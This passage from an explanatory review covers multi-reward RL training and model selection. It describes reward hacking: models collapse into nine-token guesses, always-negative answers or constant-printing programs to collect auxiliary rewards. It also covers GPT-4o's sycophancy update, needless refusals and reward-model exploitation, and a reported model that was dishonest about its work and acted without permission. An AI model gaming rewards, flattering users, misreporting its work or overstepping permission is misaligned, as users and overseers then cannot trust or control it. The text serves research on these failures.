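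The auxiliary-favouring action doesn't spread faster straight away, because the size of each update also depends on how often the policy picks the action. In one calculation, Li and colleagues use the η and ρ above and start from a policy that picks the null action 50% of the time, the auxiliary-favouring action 5% and the primary-favouring action 45%. The primary-favouring action becomes more likely at first, since it earns more reward than the null action and is already common. Eventually the policy almost never picks the null action. Because advantages average to zero over the policy, the auxiliary-favouring action, which has the higher combined reward, must then have a positive advantage and the primary-favouring action a negative one. The probability of the auxiliary-favouring action rises as a result, and reaches 99% after 10,235 updates.

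If the true reward gives correctness a weight of 0.9 and brevity a weight of 0.1, it rises during the first phase of training and then falls towards 0.19, although the action that favours correctness would earn 0.83. Someone who stopped the run early would see only the improvement.

### How far weights can help

The obvious remedy is to give the primary reward a larger weight. A weighted sum isn't symmetric, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but the averages are easy to compute. With weights w_P and w_A, the primary-favouring action's average total exceeds the auxiliary-favouring action's by

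(1 − η)(ρw_P − w_A).

The weights therefore fix the problem only if ρw_P > w_A, which means the ratio of the primary weight to the auxiliary weight must exceed 1/ρ. That is about 1.1 for a task with a 90% success rate, 2 for one with 50%, and 10 for one with 10%. Compatibility does not affect this threshold. Real training sets mix easy and hard problems, and a ratio high enough for the hardest ones gives brevity very little influence on the easy ones.

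This threshold is exact for Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. In GRPO, the division can cancel the weight. For example, if all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong, only one is short, and the auxiliary weight is 0.01, the short response gets a reward of 0.01 and the other seven get 0. The short response's advantage is then √7, or about 2.65, the same as it would be with a weight of 1.

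Li and colleagues calculated how large the auxiliary weight can be, as a fraction of the primary weight, before training selects the wrong action. These figures are for η = 0.

| Primary success rate ρ | Dr.GRPO | GRPO, starting mostly with the primary-favouring action | GRPO, starting mostly with the auxiliary-favouring action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
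| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

With GRPO, the auxiliary weight can be larger than the 1/ρ rule allows on easy tasks, but it has to be smaller on hard ones. The 0 in the last row means that even an auxiliary weight one-thousandth of the primary weight was too large.

This analysis describes a much simpler process than language model training, with one prompt, fixed η and ρ, and averaged updates that have no sampling noise. A real language model shares its parameters across prompts and can get better at the primary task, which raises ρ. The theorem also requires an auxiliary reward that the policy can collect every time, a condition that fits a token limit better than a judge's rating of clarity. It describes the eventual result of training but not how long that result takes to appear. In one calculation with η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, the takeover took a million updates, so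 a real run could finish long before it happened.

### What happened in language models

Li and colleagues tested whether the prediction carries over by training Qwen3 language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on maths and programming problems. Each run combined a reward for correctness with one of four auxiliary rewards. Two were reasonable, rewarding answers under 200 tokens and programs that run in under 60 milliseconds. The other two were deliberately flawed. One rewarded negative final answers, though only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer, and the other rewarded programs that finish within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did.

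The table gives pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct, for the 4-billion-parameter model. The last column is for a method called gating.

| Auxiliary reward | Before training | Correctness only | Plain sum | Gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 tokens | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.220 | 0.581 |
| Negative answer | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.632 |
| Program under 60 ms | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.350 | 0.595 |
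| Program under 3 ms | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.108 | 0.585 |

When the rewards were simply added together, answers to the maths problems shrank to an average of nine tokens and consisted only of a template with a guessed number. Under the reward for negative answers, nearly every final answer became negative. In one example, the smaller model wrote a sentence that looked like reasoning and then added a negative constant. The programs exited almost at once, and the published examples print a constant without reading their input.

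Accuracy alone can hide such a collapse. In the first row, training on the plain sum nearly triples the model's score. Before training, the model's answers averaged 497 tokens against a limit of 512, so many were probably cut off before they reached a result, and a bare guess scores better than an unfinished answer. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on problems that were very hard for it, ended up with answers of about eight tokens and an accuracy of 17.2%, not far below the 20.1% it reached when trained on correctness alone. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with the negative-answer reward was about as accurate as with correctness-only training for most of its run, then fell to 4.4%, compared with 70.8% for correctness-only training.

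Li and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the negative-answer reward at auxiliary weights from 0.5 down to 0.1. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with almost all answers negative and an accuracy of 2% to 3%, compared with 31% for correctness alone. Weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for the auxiliary reward protected the larger model from the negative-answer reward (0.616) but not from the brevity reward (0.213). Weights tuned on one model or reward may therefore fail on another.

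Two standard safeguards also failed on the brevity reward. The first was a penalty for drifting from the original model. A small penalty did not prevent the collapse, and a large one stopped the model from learning. The second safeguard raises the brevity reward's weight while fewer than half the answers are short and lowers it otherwise. Once short answers took over, the weight fell to zero within about twenty steps and training continued on correctness alone, yet the model still ended with nine-token answers. It may have failed to recover because it no longer produced any reasoned answers for the correctness reward to reinforce.

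### Crediting the auxiliary reward only after success

Gating removes the credit for auxiliary-only responses. Li and colleagues use the rule

R = R_P (1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ),

where λ is a positive number that controls the bonus. With λ = 1, a correct and short answer scores 1, a correct long answer scores 0.5, and a wrong answer scores 0 whatever its length. In the earlier example with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the auxiliary-favouring action now earns 0.10 on average and the primary-favouring action 0.505. Theorem 2 proves that GRPO's average update then selects the primary-favouring action for any λ, provided that ρ is above 0 and η below 1.

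It matters that a correct long answer still earns some credit. Li and colleagues also tried giving credit only to responses that satisfied both rewards, and pass@4 on the brevity task fell to 0.219. Under that rule, a long answer earns nothing even when it is correct, so guessing without working through the problem can be the most likely way to score.

Gating reached 0.581 on the same task, against 0.220 for the plain sum, and its answers were 44% shorter than those of the model trained only on correctness. That model reached 0.634, so brevity still lowered the score by about five points. Gating also did not limit brevity to correct answers. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 38.6% of responses were short and wrong, compared with about 7% after correctness-only training. Such responses receive no reward, but on a problem that the model would fail anyway, a short wrong answer scores no worse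 than a long one.

Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, found other limits to gating when they trained models on maths, programming, instruction following and writing together. Their setup standardises each reward separately within a group and then adds the results. If all eight responses to a maths problem are correct, the correctness reward no longer separates them and the length reward alone determines their order. Standardising also magnifies small differences, so a trivial difference in length can lower a response's score more than a wrong answer does. If one of the eight correct responses has a length reward 0.01 below the others, its combined score is −2.47. In a group where half the responses are wrong and earn neither reward, each wrong response gets −1.87.

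When the primary reward is graded, the auxiliary reward can still favour the worse of two passing responses, because the gate only affects responses that fail. For one 4-billion-parameter model, removing the gated rewards raised the maths score by 7.9 points but lowered the writing score by 5.3.

Leng and colleagues instead adjust the auxiliary scores so that they never favour a response with a lower primary score. By default, their method also ignores auxiliary differences among responses with a perfect primary score. It gave better average results than leaving the gated rewards unadjusted or dropping them. But the default removes the incentive to prefer a short correct answer to a long one, which Li and colleagues' gate was meant to provide, so designers still have to decide how much they want brevity.

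### Finding out which reward to trust

A gate needs a primary reward, which must be satisfied before the other rewards count. Li and colleagues propose a way to choose it, called anchor election. They train a separate copy of the original model on each reward alone for 300 steps. They then generate text with each copy and measure how much more probable that text is under the copy than under the original model, averaged per token. The reward with the smallest value of this measure, the reverse KL divergence, becomes the anchor, or primary reward.

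The idea is that a model exploiting a loophole produces text that the original model would almost never write. Drift is therefore measured on text sampled from the trained copy, because samples from the original would seldom contain the new behaviour. On the brevity task, the 4-billion-parameter model drifted by 4.18 when trained on brevity and 1.01 when trained on correctness. The order was reversed when drift was measured on the original model's text, with 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness. Across both model sizes and all four tasks, training on the auxiliary reward caused 2.8 to 23 times as much drift as training on correctness, so the method always chose correctness.

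These were easy cases, since the model could earn each auxiliary reward with a crude trick that the original model hardly ever used. The method selects the reward that the model can satisfy with its most ordinary behaviour. A reward for complete sentences would probably cause less drift than a reward for solving hard problems, and so would become the anchor. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift does not guarantee agreement with the true reward. The separate runs are useful beyond choosing the anchor, because they show what behaviour each reward produces on its own.

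### A sum of five rewards

The same pattern can appear with rewards chosen for practical reasons. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. Its reward was a weighted sum of five parts. One was F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. A second rewarded answers supported by the retrieved passages. The other three penalised the number of searches, repeated searches and badly formed search commands.

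At step 500, the model's answers exactly matched the correct ones on about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50 and the score for supported answers to about 88%, but exact matches had fallen to about 19.9%. Verma says reward and accuracy split at about step 1,302, when the run collapsed into overlong, degenerate output, but these figures show accuracy already falling by step 1,000. Doubling the maximum length did not prevent another collapse at step 1,416. The size of the earlier fall in accuracy is uncertain because Verma at first compared checkpoints on about 36 questions per data set, where the margin of error can be 16 points.

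Verma's explanation agrees with the two-action model in that a model can collect the easier parts of the reward without answering correctly. To prevent this, Verma used a smooth gate that multiplies the four behavioural parts by F1 · σ(F1), where σ is the logistic function. The multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. If nearly every answer is wrong, the multiplier stays near 0 and the model can't learn from the behavioural rewards, so Verma advises doing other training first for very hard tasks.

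When Verma trained on F1 alone, the model made many pointless searches and the run collapsed by about step 600, so the four extra rewards were not the whole problem. A run with the ungated sum lasted longer but did worse than the gated version. The tests that removed one part at a time were mostly unfinished, so it isn't clear which parts helped.

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the primary reward signal that had limited flattery. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the new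 reward.

### When an added reward removes a shortcut

An extra reward can also fix a fault that the primary reward does not fix. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems, with access to web search and a Python interpreter. In some runs they put an irrelevant tag, such as one resembling a web index number, on every factual question. They rewarded the model only for a correct final answer.

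They then put the tag on maths problems, where searching doesn't help. On a set of school-level problems, the rate of searches rose from 0.9% without the tag to 40.1% with it. Accuracy hardly changed (84.4% without the tag, 83.0% with it), because the model could ignore the search results and still get the answer right. A reward for correct answers therefore did little to discourage the shortcut.

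Yang and colleagues added a second reward, a penalty of 0.5 for each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary. Searches on the tagged problems fell to 0.2%, and accuracy was 92.8%. Each result comes from a single run of 30 training steps. They report results for the penalised models only on maths, where a model that had stopped searching altogether would look just as good. Results on factual questions would show whether the penalised models still searched when they needed to.

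The search penalty differs from the brevity reward in what the model can most easily do to score better. The easiest way to be brief is to stop reasoning, which makes a right answer less likely. On a maths problem, the easiest way to avoid the search penalty is to leave out a search that contributed nothing, which doesn't change the chance of a right answer. It doesn't matter that one is a bonus and the other a penalty, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so a bonus of 1 for short answers has the same effect as a penalty of 1 for long ones. The search penalty could still conflict with correctness on factual questions if the judge penalised searches that were needed, since the model could then avoid the penalty by guessing. The size of the penalty also matters, because a correct answer with two needless calls scores 0, the same as a wrong answer with none.

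An added reward also has to measure what it is supposed to measure. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Their simplest reward favoured refusal in doubtful cases, and a judge model classified 42.6% of the smallest model's responses as reward hacking, which included needless refusals. This fell to 25.5% when they added a reward for words shared with a reference answer, but they also removed the bonus for refusing in doubtful cases, so the added reward may not account for the whole drop.

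Yao and colleagues then added a check on visual evidence, which rewarded responses for naming things in the image and penalised words found in neither the reference answer nor a list of the image's contents. Hacking rose to 27.7%. The rise was small, between 7 and 11 responses out of 320, but it occurred at all four model sizes. A model can pass such a check by listing objects without using them to answer the question. On questions about charts, they used a language model to judge whether the response was based on the image, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They attribute the difference to the reliability of the check, which is plausible, but the task also changed.

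## What does an aggregate score hide when a model is chosen?

After training, developers have to decide which model to release. Many compare the candidates by a single aggregate score, such as the average over several criteria or benchmarks. Like an aggregate reward, an aggregate score can be the same for models with very different strengths.

### Different profiles with the same total

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, call this weakness "profile aliasing" when it affects rewards. They trained language models on maths problems with separate rewards for correctness, format and length. With equal weights, a correct answer in the wrong format, [1, 0, 0], gets the same total as a wrong answer in the right format, [0, 1, 0], like the two answers to the problem about 46⁹²⁵. Other weights separate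 these two profiles but can make others equal. With a weight of 1.5 for correctness and 0.75 for each of the other rewards, a correct answer that fails on format and length scores 1.5, as does a wrong answer that passes on both.

The format and length rewards were easy to earn. A response earned the format reward if it consisted of reasoning followed by an answer, each in its own tags. The length reward was 1 for responses of up to 2,800 tokens and fell to 0 at 3,000, the maximum length.

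In a run with equal weights, the aggregate reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between steps 35 and 40, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. By subtraction, the format and length rewards together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. Choosing between these two checkpoints by aggregate reward would have meant taking the one that solved about a third as many problems. Responses also became much shorter, although a 50-token response earns no more for length than one of 2,800 tokens. A likely reason is that short responses almost always close their tags before reaching the limit.

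As in the collapses that Li and colleagues produced with two rewards, the model then has trouble recovering, because the accuracy reward has no effect when all eight responses in a group are wrong. If every problem were equally hard, 9% of groups would have no correct response at an accuracy of 0.258, and 47% at 0.090. Both shares are higher in practice because real problems differ in difficulty.

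To prevent this, Yuan and colleagues propose adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), which recalculates the weights during training. Each reward gets a priority, the product of three signals that are larger if the reward's average is below that of the others, if its values vary a lot, and if it has stopped improving. The weights are proportional to these priorities. The first signal is

log(1 + e^(5(m − mᵢ))),

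where mᵢ is the reward's recent average and m is the mean of those averages. If format and length had scored equally at step 35, this signal alone would have set the weights to about 1.82 for accuracy and 0.59 for each of the others. A correct answer that failed on both format and length would then have earned more (1.82) than a wrong answer that passed on both (1.18).

### Choosing among five models

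Yuan and colleagues tested five versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on three sets of maths problems. One was the original model, and the other four differed only in how training weighted the three rewards. Two of these were trained with an earlier method, DRBO, which also changes the weights during training. Its "inverse" form gives more weight to the rewards with the lowest scores, and its "delta" form gives more weight to those that have recently improved most. All scores are out of 100.

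| Model | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRBO-delta | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
| DRBO-inverse | 43.52 | 97.03 | 96.91 | 79.15 |
| Equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |
| Before training | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |

Anyone choosing by the average score would take DRBO-delta. The most accurate model, AMRP, ranks fourth of five by that measure. The model trained with equal weights averages almost 30 points more than the untrained model, although it solves far fewer problems. The untrained model is more accurate than all three models with the highest averages.

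One problem with the average is that its format and length scores measure nearly the same thing. They differ by less than one point for every trained model, because a response that reaches the token limit usually loses credit for both. AMRP's format score is 93.20 on the easiest problem set and 42.71 on the hardest. Yuan and colleagues explain that long reasoning on the hardest set often reaches the limit before the model has closed its tags. The average therefore nearly counts one property twice and accuracy once. For AMRP to overtake DRBO-delta, accuracy would need about 73% of the total weight, or 5.4 times as much as each of the other criteria.

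The average would still be the right basis for choosing a model if users valued a point of format or length as much as a point of accuracy. That might be true where people check every answer anyway, and an unfinished or badly laid out response wastes as much of their time as a wrong one. DRBO-delta scores 9.6 points lower than AMRP on accuracy but more than 25 points higher on each of the other two criteria, so it would be the better choice for those users and the worse choice for someone who wants the problems solved.

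The method with the highest average score can also have the highest accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues repeated the experiment on DeepSeek-Math-7B, AMRP led on both, with an average of 70.97 and an accuracy of 18.60. Training with equal weights raised accuracy from 8.49 to 15.87 instead of lowering it. The untrained model solved so few problems that its accuracy could not have fallen much.

The conflict reappeared in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to answer questions with citations. On questions that call for long explanations, training with equal weights raised the citation score from 38.87 to 71.71 but lowered correctness from 21.67 to 14.83, so the average of the two rose from 30.27 to 43.27. In one example from the citation experiments, a retrieved passage contained the right answer, "Rob Davies", but the response was a fluent, cited description of the Department of Trade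 and Industry that never mentioned him.

The size of AMRP's lead is less certain than the ranking suggests. Each result comes from a single run, and the hardest of the three maths sets contains only 30 different problems. Yuan and colleagues also tried other settings for AMRP on Qwen3, and the table shows the highest accuracy from any of them. The lowest was 54.45, which is above both forms of DRBO but slightly below the untrained model. A fixed weighting of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the other two objectives reached 45.92, so giving accuracy more weight helped but did not prevent the loss. None of this affects the point about selection, since the average would rank the five models in the same order however they were produced.

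### A flattering update to ChatGPT

A criterion missing from the evaluation cannot lower the aggregate score, however badly a model does on it. This happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and, by OpenAI's account, passed its review.

The company usually tests small changes to training separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates it. It ran tests on data sets covering maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model. Safety evaluations focused on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Finally, a small number of users tried the model in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the current one in ordinary use.

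OpenAI's tests on data sets generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the evaluations required for release tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good results and launched the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

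The A/B test was a weak check on this change. The measures OpenAI lists for such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained partly on those ratings should do well in a test that counts them, whether or not the flattery is good for anyone.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on Monday, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

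OpenAI believed that the combined changes had weakened the primary reward signal and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. The model's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Without an experiment to separate the changes, the case is better evidence of how a review can fail than of which reward caused the problem.

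Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy to its release evaluations and committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B tests look good. In September 2026, it cancelled the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less prone to laziness than before but had got worse in two areas: it was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the cancellation and that the concerns came from internal tests.

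Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. An average over the two could have improved even if the model stayed within scope less often, provided the gain in persistence was large enough. OpenAI made honesty and permission conditions for release, so greater persistence could not make up for losses on either.

### Models with equal scores

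Separate scores would distinguish all five Qwen3 models, but not two models that score the same on every criterion and still work differently. This problem is usually called underspecification, after *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. The procedure then gives no basis for choosing a model that uses the intended features, even if it can produce one.

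In an underspecified problem, a model without the shortcut can score as well as one that uses it, unlike in the case of the cow and the pasture, where training pushes every network to use the background. Something as arbitrary as the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made in training) may then determine whether a model learns the shortcut.

To test for underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues train the same model many times with different seeds and confirm that the copies have nearly equal test scores. They then apply a stress test, an evaluation designed to probe one behaviour. If the copies all do equally badly, the training data may be unsuitable. If their results differ, ordinary testing has left that behaviour undetermined.

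In one study, researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The copies averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on damaged ones.

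The same thing happened with a medical model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Ten copies differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. Their AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample did not explain the whole difference in variation (p = 0.007). Two copies gave almost equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed for the fifth. A hospital could not have learned from a copy's standard score how it would perform with a new camera.

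The clearest evidence about shortcuts comes from language models. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to work out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then stress-tested the copies on sentences in which one of the two candidates is named by profession and the wording alone determines the answer. For each profession, they measured how much a copy's answer changed with the pronoun's gender, and correlated these changes with the percentage of women in that profession in the United States. A model that ignores gender stereotypes should show no correlation, but the copies' correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. On a second task, judging how similar two sentences are, they ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

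Choosing the most accurate copy would not have avoided the stereotypes. On the pronoun task, the rank correlation between accuracy and reliance on gender was 0.08, with a confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.29. A copy with weaker stereotypes therefore need not be less accurate. But all the copies had some stereotypes, so picking a better seed would have reduced the shortcut without removing it.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on each of five data sets. In some pools only the starting weights differed, and in others only the order of the training examples or the units that training temporarily switched off. They compared the features that attribution methods ranked highest in pairs of networks that had similar accuracy and gave the same answer to the same input. The overlap indicated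 that such networks may rely on different features. On the non-image data, varying the starting weights generally produced the least overlap. The researchers warn that low overlap is not conclusive evidence of different causal mechanisms, because an attribution map only estimates what the network uses.

Researchers can also search for such differences deliberately. *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026) describes three high-performing models trained on METABRIC, a collection of data on breast cancer patients. None of the genes most important to these models' predictions were among those most important in ten ordinary training runs. A researcher who had explained only one of the ordinary models might have mistaken its list of genes for a finding about the disease.

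A small difference in score can also be weak grounds for choosing a model. In simulations for medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) found that a lead of about one percentage point was highly likely to produce a false claim that one method was better, whatever the size of the test set. The simulations assume that retraining shifts scores by about a point. That estimate comes from data sets with only a few hundred samples, so the problem may be smaller on larger data sets.

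### When the model being chosen is a reward model

Underspecification matters more for a reward model, because a second model then trains on its scores and can learn to exploit its mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, combining five pretraining seeds with five seeds for the final training. Reward models with 770 million parameters matched human preferences between summaries 69.3% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.7 points, so this measure would give a developer little reason to choose one over another.

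Eisenstein and colleagues then had the reward models choose the best of 16 responses. Two models with different pretraining seeds chose different responses more than half the time, for both summaries and conversations. When they trained a language model on the scores of one reward model, the reward models' scores for its output agreed less and less. The language model had moved away from the kind of text the 25 reward models had been tested on, and towards whatever its own reward model happened to score highly.

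Combining five reward models into one score gave better results than using a single model, especially when the five were pretrained with different seeds. Reward hacking persisted because all five models made some of the same errors. Summaries still became too short when training rewarded factual consistency and too wordy when it rewarded quality.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives one reason. Accuracy measures how often a reward model ranks two responses correctly, but not how far apart it scores them. Squeezing the true reward's scores together without changing their order gives a perfectly accurate reward model. In the paper's experiments, this model produced worse policies than less accurate ones, because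 training is slow when rewards barely differ.

### Reporting each criterion separately

Separate scores would have exposed the loss of accuracy in the Qwen3 models, and they let users apply their own weights. But they don't show which criteria each response meets. Suppose a program can use an answer only if it is both correct and properly tagged. On each problem set, the share of usable answers is at most the lower of the two scores and at least their sum minus 100%. Averaged over the three sets, this share is between 46.7% and 51.2% for DRBO-delta and between 39.4% and 60.7% for AMRP, so either model could be the better choice for this user.

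Averaging each reward separately hides which rewards occur together in the same response. Counting each combination of rewards, or profile, would show this. Yuan and colleagues do so during training for the profile [0, 1, 1], a wrong answer that passes on format and length. Such responses became frequent with equal weights and were much rarer with AMRP. Counting them requires no extra measurement because training already computes all three rewards for every response.

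Separate scores can also share a source of error. In another experiment, on open-ended questions, Yuan and colleagues used one reward model to score helpfulness, correctness and coherence, both in training and in the final comparison. The three scores mostly rose together, and AMRP's average was only slightly higher than that of equal weights (for Qwen3, 79.50 against 78.92). This agreement is weak evidence that the responses improved, because a response that exploits a flaw in the reward model could raise all three scores.

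Someone also has to think of a criterion before models can be scored on it. D'Amour and colleagues could tell the BERT copies apart by their reliance on gender only because they already suspected that shortcut and had sentences that could reveal it. OpenAI's testers had noticed something odd about GPT-4o, but there was no sycophancy score to weigh against the other scores.

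## Can a breakdown by objective show which one the model served?

The weights on a set of rewards do not reliably show which of them a trained model will serve. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained an agent (a program that chooses actions) to play Pacman for four rewards: 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill, 20 to 160 for a ghost and −10 for dying. With equal weights on all four, the agent concentrated on normal pills, which are worth little individually but fill the maze.

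Separate scores show how much reward an agent earned for each objective, but not which objective led to a particular move. Reward decomposition addresses this by splitting the agent's estimate of future reward into one part per objective. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers, ten of which explain an action by its expected reward. Eight of those ten use reward decomposition.

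### Splitting an estimate into parts

Many reinforcement learning methods learn a Q-value, written Q(s, a). This is the total future reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The agent then picks the action with the highest Q-value. A single number gives no reason for the choice, so Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, learn a separate value Q_c for each reward c, such that

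Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₖ(s, a).

The parts are useful only if they all describe the same policy. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives the rewards r₁, …, rₖ and arrives in state s′. The learning method then takes two steps:

1. It adds up the parts to find the action a⁺ with the highest total in s′.
2. It moves each Q_c(s, a) towards r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺), where γ is a number just below 1 that discounts later rewards.

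Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that the parts converge to the correct values for the best overall policy if the problem is small enough to store every value in a table.

HRA (hybrid reward architecture), an earlier method, estimates a separate value for each reward as if the agent will next do whatever is best for that reward alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested it on a small grid containing gold and treasure, where taking the treasure ends the episode. Directly below the treasure, the HRA agent walked into a wall until time ran out. HRA had calculated the value for gold as if the agent would fetch the gold next, and the value for treasure as if it would take the treasure. The sum therefore included both rewards for waiting but only one for taking the treasure. A breakdown of that sum correctly explains why the agent walked into the wall, because the agent acts on the sum, but it misstates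 the rewards the agent will collect.

### Explaining one choice

Juozapaitis and colleagues explain why an agent prefers one action to another by subtracting the second action's value for each objective from the first's. They call the resulting list a reward difference explanation. Suppose a language model is choosing between responses A and B, and A's values minus B's are −0.4 for correctness, +0.5 for format and +0.3 for brevity. The differences sum to 0.4, so the model prefers A even though A has a lower value for correctness.

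A list with a dozen rewards is harder to read, so they also define a minimal sufficient explanation, which has a positive and a negative part. The positive part is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. In the example, the disadvantages total 0.4, and format alone outweighs them. The negative part is the smallest set of disadvantages that makes all of those advantages necessary. They find it by adding up the advantages in the positive part, leaving out the smallest, and looking for the smallest set of disadvantages whose total exceeds the result. Format is the only advantage in the positive part here, so the result is 0, and the loss of correctness exceeds it. If format were worth only +0.3, the positive part would also need brevity, and the loss of correctness would have to exceed 0.3, which it does.

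By the same numbers, A would trail B by 0.1 without the format reward but would still lead by 0.1 without the brevity reward. They don't show what a model retrained without the format reward would do. As MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) note in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the parts describe only the policy the agent has already learned.

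Juozapaitis and colleagues found a surprising case in Lunar Lander, a simulation of landing a spacecraft. The agent earns 100 points for a safe landing, loses 100 for a crash and loses points for using fuel. It also gets shaping rewards, extra rewards meant to guide learning, for things like approaching the pad and keeping its speed down. Close to the pad, where avoiding a crash should matter most, the explanation for firing the main engine consisted of the speed and distance rewards. The rewards for the actual task hardly affected this decision or most others. This couldn't be seen from the agent's results, because it landed safely. Low speed near the pad is a good guide to a safe landing, so this dependence is worth knowing about but is not a proven fault.

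MacGlashan and colleagues adapt decomposition to agents with continuous actions, such as how hard to fire an engine. They point out that a reward can have a large value without affecting the decision, if the agent will receive most of it whatever it does. Their influence measure therefore compares the direction in which training would push the action with and without reward i:

Iᵢ = λ‖∇ₐQ − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ‖,

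where Q₋ᵢ is the total without reward i and λ is a step size. Because Q is a sum, this equals λ times the slope of reward i's own weighted value. In their Lunar Lander agents, too, the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout training.

They also used the measure to diagnose a simulated two-legged robot that stood still instead of walking. Early in training, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, so they suspected that the penalty was discouraging attempts to walk. To test this, they started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1. The robot made significantly more progress early in training, which is better evidence for the diagnosis than the influence scores alone.

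The parts are estimates, and they can contain errors that don't show in the total. Juozapaitis and colleagues found large positive values for penalties, which can never be positive, and traced them to errors that began in the optimiser and grew during training. MacGlashan and colleagues advise comparing each part with the reward the agent goes on to receive.

### What people learn from a breakdown

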